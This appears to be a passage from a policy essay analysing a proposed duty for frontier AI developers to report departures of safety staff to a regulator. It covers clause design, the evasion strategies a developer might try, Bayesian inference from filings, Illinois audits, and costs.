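Making a leaver's statement optional avoids forcing anyone to accuse a former employer, but filing one can mark a person as a likely objector. Suppose five of the six objectors at the invented developer file statements, along with two of the other 24 leavers. If the company learns that someone filed, even without seeing the statement, there is a 71% chance (five in seven) that this person objected. The regulator should therefore send the same form to every leaver's personal address and never tell the company which ones came back blank. If it needs to show the company part of a statement, it should ask the leaver first.

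A standard form also makes it harder to single out one person with a damaging description. But people can tick "no" thirty times without thinking, so a few factual questions and a phone call would probably get more information from them than a long form would.

The leaver also needs to see what the company files and to get mistakes corrected. For the hospital system, Thomashower cites a 2000 report by Congress's audit office, which found inaccurate information in about a third of the 79 reports on restricted privileges it examined. Doctors can attach a statement to a report, but according to the petition, no statement clears a surgeon's name once the report is on file.

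A developer should therefore have to send the leaver a copy of its report on the day it files. If she disputes a fact, an official who can demand documents should rule on it within, say, 30 days. Unlike the health department in *Doe*, the official should be able to ask whether there was an investigation and what the company told the leaver about it. If the evidence supports neither side, the official should record the fact as disputed. Anyone who received the original report should receive the correction.

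This right needs a limit when a report contains a colleague's complaint. The leaver should be able to learn what the complaint alleges and answer it, but the regulator could withhold the colleague's name if revealing it would expose the colleague to reprisals.

A duty to preserve safety test results and messages about release decisions would help prevent their deletion. The duty should apply at all times, because if it began only when someone gave notice, a manager could delete the files beforehand. Keeping these records for two years would comfortably cover the twelve months of objections that an exit report has to describe. Keeping every message for that long would create privacy and security risks, so the duty should apply only to channels that staff use for safety work.

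Preserving records doesn't help if nobody wrote the conversation down. The law could also require a short record of each major release decision, listing any unresolved objections or stating that there were none. Every member of the safety team could add to it before the release. Writing down a concern would then be an ordinary step in releasing a model, and a manager who wanted no record of one would have to leave a required document incomplete or make a false statement in it.

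Developers might object that anyone suing them could use such records as evidence. A legislature could bar claimants from using the exit report itself to prove negligence, while still allowing them to use the underlying emails and test results. That would remove one reason to keep the report vague without protecting a company that ignored a warning. A manager who fears the emails themselves would still have a reason to delete them, so the law would still need to penalize failing to keep them.

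## A combined rule tested against each strategy

A developer that finds one strategy blocked may switch to another, so the defences need testing together. The rule below combines most of them as an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it.

1. A person holds a covered role if they spend at least a fifth of their working time testing models for dangerous abilities, building safeguards or assessing the risks of a release, or if they approve such work. Job titles are irrelevant, and contractors count.
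2. Every quarter the developer sends the regulator a dated register of everyone in a covered role, with a sentence on each person's work and a reason for every removal.
3. The developer reports everyone who leaves a covered role, whatever the reason. Dismissals, layoffs, lapsed contracts and moves to other work in the company all count.
4. The deadline runs from the day either side gives notice, in speech or in writing. The developer has four days to send the person's name, role and last working day, and 14 days to send a full report.
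5. The duty covers anyone who held a covered role in the twelve months before notice.
6. The developer may not limit what a leaver tells the regulator, or promise her any particular wording in its report. It must list everything of value it gave her beyond ordinary pay.
7. The leaver may send the regulator a sealed statement within the same 14 days. The official reads it before the developer's report, and shows the developer only the parts she agrees to share.
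8. The developer's report answers a fixed list of factual questions, such as whether she raised a safety objection in the past year. If it accuses her of something, it must supply dated records and explain how it treated other staff for similar conduct. It has seven days to reply to anything the official shows it.
9. Reports stay confidential. The regulator publishes only the number of people in covered roles at each developer.
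10. A missing or false report or register entry costs the developer up to $1 million a day until it corrects the problem.

### The head of testing gives notice

Suppose the head of biological-risk testing objects in February 2027 to a release planned for 5 April. Nobody repeats the tests she is worried about, and on Monday 1 March she resigns. The developer could try any of the following, some of them before she gives notice:

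| What the developer tries | Clause that answers it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rename her job "research lead" | 1 and 2: her work keeps her on the register | Divide the job among four successors who each spend 15% of the week on it |
| Move her to a product team | 3 and 5: it must report the move, and her resignation if she leaves within a year | Leave her in the job but stop inviting her to release meetings |
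| Pay her $400,000 to call the departure mutual | 6: she can still tell the regulator everything | Hint that her reference depends on her discretion |
| Ask her to think it over until after the release | 4: spoken notice starts the deadline | Keep her undecided by promising new tests |
| Accuse her of mishandling documents | 8: it must supply dates and comparable cases | Brief a journalist anonymously |
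| File nothing | 10: the fine grows every day | Gamble that nobody checks |
| Replace her with someone unlikely to object | None | Continue with every later hire |

If the developer obeys the rule, an official can call her by 5 March. Both accounts arrive by 15 March and the developer's reply by 22 March, two weeks before the release.

But no clause lets the official postpone the release, so the developer could still go ahead on 5 April despite a well-documented warning. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from July, might help. According to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would have to refer any model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An official could pass the head of testing's warning to the verifier. As defined in the U.S. House of Representatives'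 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

Clause 6 goes further than current law. California's SB 53 already forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from disclosing certain dangers or violations, as Kodama and Chen describe, and Illinois has copied the ban. Neither ban clearly covers someone who left because the company kept shortening its tests but who doesn't believe this broke the law or created a catastrophic danger.

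Excluding the head of testing from meetings is hard to prove, because she would keep her title, her salary and most of her work. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have promised to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to keep their risk managers independent. A regulator could treat a deliberate exclusion as a breach of that promise, but would probably learn of it only if she reported it.

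### How one defence weakens another

A drafter could cover the four successors by lowering the threshold in clause 1 from a fifth of the week to a tenth. But that would also cover engineers who run an occasional safety test, and most of their departures would be routine.

The extra reports take up time that an official could spend on likelier cases. Suppose an official has time for 30 calls a year to people who leave the invented developer. If the duty covered only safety staff, those calls would reach all six objectors. If it covered all 430 people who leave the company in a year, 30 calls to randomly chosen leavers would reach 0.7 objectors on average. The calls are meant to find objectors whom the developer doesn't report as such, so the official can't rely on its reports to choose whom to call.

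Tighter rules on the company's response create a different problem by giving it more reason to hire people who are unlikely to object. Suppose a confidential objection costs the developer $500,000, and the developer could halve that cost if it were free to describe the departure as it liked. Clause 8 removes that freedom, so avoiding the objection is now worth $500,000 to the developer instead of $250,000. On the earlier assumptions about hiring, the expected saving from choosing a candidate who is less likely to object doubles from $20,000 to $40,000 a year.

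The developer also has more reason to act before anyone objects, because clause 6 stops it from buying silence about an objection once there is one. A manager who notices that the head of testing is uneasy could offer her a better-paid job running a laboratory in another field. If she accepts without having complained to anyone, the developer can report the move on time and truthfully answer that she raised no objection. The official could ask her whether she had concerns that she never raised. She might well say so, but she might also keep quiet out of gratitude for the new job.

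Another way to settle early is to repeat the tests. If that costs $300,000, it is worth doing to avoid a $500,000 loss but not a $250,000 one. The pressure that encourages quiet promotions and cautious hiring therefore also encourages the developer to fix the problem, and a drafter can't easily produce one effect without the others.

Confidentiality relieves the pressure on hiring and severance deals, but it leaves the response entirely to the regulator. If the official is overworked or too friendly with the industry, a warning could be ignored without anyone else knowing about it. A regulator could publish anonymous totals each year, as Illinois will do for safety incidents from 2029. The totals might show, for example, that it received 20 objections and made inquiries about two.

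### Inferring a safety problem from a filing

An official can judge how much an objection should worry them by using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule requires a starting probability that the suspicion is true, how often the evidence appears when the suspicion is true, and how often it appears when the suspicion is false.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer about to release a model has a serious unresolved safety problem. An objection filing here means a departure report or leaver's statement that mentions a safety objection to the model. Assume one arrives in 60% of cases with a serious problem and 15% of cases without one. All three figures are invented.

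Out of 1,000 such releases, 100 have a serious problem and 900 don't. The regulator receives objection filings about 60 of the 100 and 135 of the 900, or 195 in total. The chance of a serious problem, given a filing, is therefore 60 out of 195, or about 31%. As a formula:

P(problem given filing) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 0.31

The other 805 releases have no filing, and 40 of them have a serious problem. The absence of a filing therefore lowers the chance of a serious problem from 10% to about 5%. A filing is a good reason to ask questions, although more than two-thirds of filings concern releases without a serious problem.

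Now suppose that developers suppress four objection filings in five, whether by paying people, wearing them down or giving false answers. The result depends on which developers do it:

| Who suppresses filings | Filings about releases with a serious problem | Filings about other releases | Chance of a problem after a filing | Chance after no filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 135 | 31% | 5% |
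| Only developers with a serious problem | 12 | 135 | 8% | 10% |
| All developers | 12 | 27 | 31% | 9% |

If only troubled developers suppress filings, and they suppress more than three in four, a filing becomes mildly reassuring because it suggests that the developer has nothing serious to hide. At three in four, objections reach the regulator from 15% of troubled developers and 15% of the rest. Above that level, an official who still treated each filing as a warning would spend 135 of 147 inquiries on developers without a serious problem, in effect punishing them for being honest.

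If all developers suppress filings equally, the number of serious problems that the filings point to would fall from 60 to 12, but each filing that gets through would be as informative as before. An official who follows up every filing would still find a serious problem about 31% of the time, and so might think the duty was working well.

Troubled developers have more to lose from a filing, so they would probably suppress more filings. Phone calls to everyone who leaves would counteract this. If the calls recovered half of the 48 filings that troubled developers had suppressed, the regulator would have 36 filings about serious problems and 135 others. Receiving a filing would then again raise the regulator's estimate of the chance of a serious problem, to 21%.

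These results also depend on how well staff judge danger. If they objected to only 30% of the releases with a serious problem, an honest filing would raise the estimated chance of a serious problem to 18%, not 31%. A regulator would not know these rates when the duty began, but it could estimate how much developers were suppressing by having an auditor thoroughly check a sample of departures.

### Illinois audits and other ways to check

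A regulator could do some of the checking itself. US employers already report each employee's wages to state agencies every quarter for unemployment insurance. If the law allowed it, the regulator could compare those records with the register and see which employees had left the payroll without a report. The wage records would not show what anyone worked on, or whether a dismissed researcher had objected to a release.

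Outside auditors could look more closely. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and from January 2028 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

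The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its safety commitments and given them enough authority. An auditor who found that the head of testing had left in March and still had no replacement in December would have good reason to mention it.

As the Act is written, however, its audits would not check an exit-disclosure duty. They cover compliance with only one section, which deals mainly with a developer's safety framework (its published plan for managing catastrophic risk) and its reports on new models. The whistleblower protections are in another section, so the audits don't cover them. Legislators could put the duty in the audited section or extend the audits to include it.

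A developer could also promise in its framework to keep a register and report departures, though one that planned to hide departures would be unlikely to make that promise. A developer that made it would have to keep it, and the Illinois auditor would have to check that it did. California could enforce the same promise under SB 53, which makes a large developer's framework binding.

An annual audit would come too late for an urgent warning. The head of testing might leave in March and the auditor arrive in November, seven months after the model's release. The developer can also forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, and the state receives a redacted report. An auditor is therefore better suited to checking a year's registers and departures, while an official takes the urgent calls.

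A representative of the trade group TechNet complained that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. Comparing a register with a payroll is ordinary accounting. TechNet's complaint applies more to clause 1, since someone must judge whether a researcher spends a fifth of her week on safety.

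Suppose the invented developer reports 29 of its 30 safety departures and hides the departure of one researcher, whom few outsiders have heard of. That leaves 401 unreported leavers, of whom about 106, including her, had access to unreleased models. If the auditor examines the work of 40 people chosen at random from the 401, the chance of finding her is 10%. If the 40 are chosen from the 106 instead, the chance is 38%. At an hour each, the auditor could examine all 106 in less than three weeks and should find her almost every time, if the work records are accurate.

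Whether that would deter the developer depends on the sanction. With evasion at $50,000, the earlier inequality gives these chances of detection above which evasion stops paying:

| Maximum sanction | Confidential report, costing $500,000 | Public report, costing $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $365,000 ($1,000 a day for a year) | Evasion always pays | Evasion always pays |
| $1 million | 45% | Evasion always pays |
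| $3 million | 15% | 65% |
| $30 million ($1 million a day for 30 days) | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The first three sanctions come from the Illinois Act. The Act fines developers $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement of their ownership and contact details, the closest thing it has to a register. For more serious failures, such as skipping the audit, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Clause 10 takes its figure from the FRONTIER Act, which would allow up to $1 million per violation per day.

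With a 38% chance of detection, a $3 million fine would deter the developer from hiding a confidential report but not a public one. A $1 million fine would deter neither, unless the auditor checked more people. So keeping reports confidential improves compliance about as much as a much larger fine would. Actual fines would often be lower than these maximums, and hospitals paid little attention to a severe sanction that nobody imposed.

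In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties, and employees can't sue under the Act. The state's emergency management agency can impose the $1,000 daily charge itself after a hearing. An exit-disclosure duty would probably work better with that simpler procedure and a larger charge.

Federal law may change this before the first Illinois audit. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of that month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President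 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That question could also apply to a state exit-disclosure duty, if a court regarded the duty as a form of risk transparency.

Illinois also plans to let developers satisfy its Act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. The conditions for designation concern incident reports, catastrophic risk and audits, and none mentions departures. If legislators added a duty to report departures to the Act without requiring the same duty in an equivalent federal law, a developer might argue that following the federal law excused it from reporting any departures.

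Federal verifiers might be better placed than the Illinois auditors to check departures. Trahan's office describes an ongoing assessment with access to unredacted records at any time, so a verifier could examine a resignation before the release it concerned. An earlier draft from June would also have given auditors full access to staff, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That access would be valuable because a departed researcher's colleagues often know whether she objected.

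### Is the duty worth its costs?

A critic could accept all ten clauses and still argue that the duty would do more harm than good. The invented developer releases four models a year. If 10% have a serious unresolved problem, that is 0.4 models a year, and staff would file objections to 60% of those, or 0.24. Suppose officials would have learned of half of these objections anyway, because people like Jacob Coxon publish their reasons. That leaves 0.12 useful warnings a year. If one in ten leads the developer to fix the problem, the duty results in 0.012 fixes a year, or one every 83 years.

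If the registers, reports, legal advice and official time cost $1 million a year, each problem fixed would cost about $83 million. The side effects could be worse. If cautious hiring and unwritten concerns raised the share of releases with a serious problem from 10% to 10.3%, the duty would cause as many problems as it fixed.

The critic could add that the burden falls on the wrong companies. A developer with 150 safety staff files 30 reports a year, while one with no safety staff files none. Most of those 30 people leave for ordinary reasons and may not want their names in a government file. Regulators could instead spend the money on testing models directly, which doesn't depend on anyone resigning.

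This is a serious case, but it relies heavily on the assumption that only one warning in ten leads to a fix. The share could be higher, because an official who calls within days of a resignation can ask for a particular test result before the model comes out. If half of the warnings led to a fix, the duty would result in 0.06 fixes a year at about $17 million each. The side effects would then have to raise the share of troubled releases from 10% to 11.5% to cancel the benefit. The calculation also leaves out problems that the developer fixes to keep its staff from resigning.

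The potential damage could justify even the higher price. Illinois and California start to count a risk as catastrophic at roughly $1 billion in damage, and fixing a problem that had a one-in-ten chance of causing that much would be worth $100 million.

The alternatives don't provide the same information either. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report in Illinois involve harm that has already happened, and the audits are annual. Testing models directly would often be better than waiting for a resignation, but testers need to know where to look, and a departing researcher can sometimes tell them.

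Industry estimates of the cost of regulation are inconclusive. The chief economist of CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and it covers every kind of state AI law. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A drafter could exempt small businesses by using Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue.

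The critic's point about companies without safety staff is harder to answer. Publishing each developer's safety headcount would expose a company that had none, but the rule would not require it to hire any.

A confidential duty limited to safety staff at large developers therefore seems worth trying, though small changes in the assumptions could reverse that judgement. A public duty covering all staff seems unwise, because it would make objections more damaging to the developer and harder to find among hundreds of routine reports. A legislature could make the narrower duty expire after three years unless renewed, as the June draft would have done with its audit and transparency requirements. By then the regulator should know how often its calls had led a developer to change a release, but it would have much more trouble learning how many concerns staff had stopped writing down.
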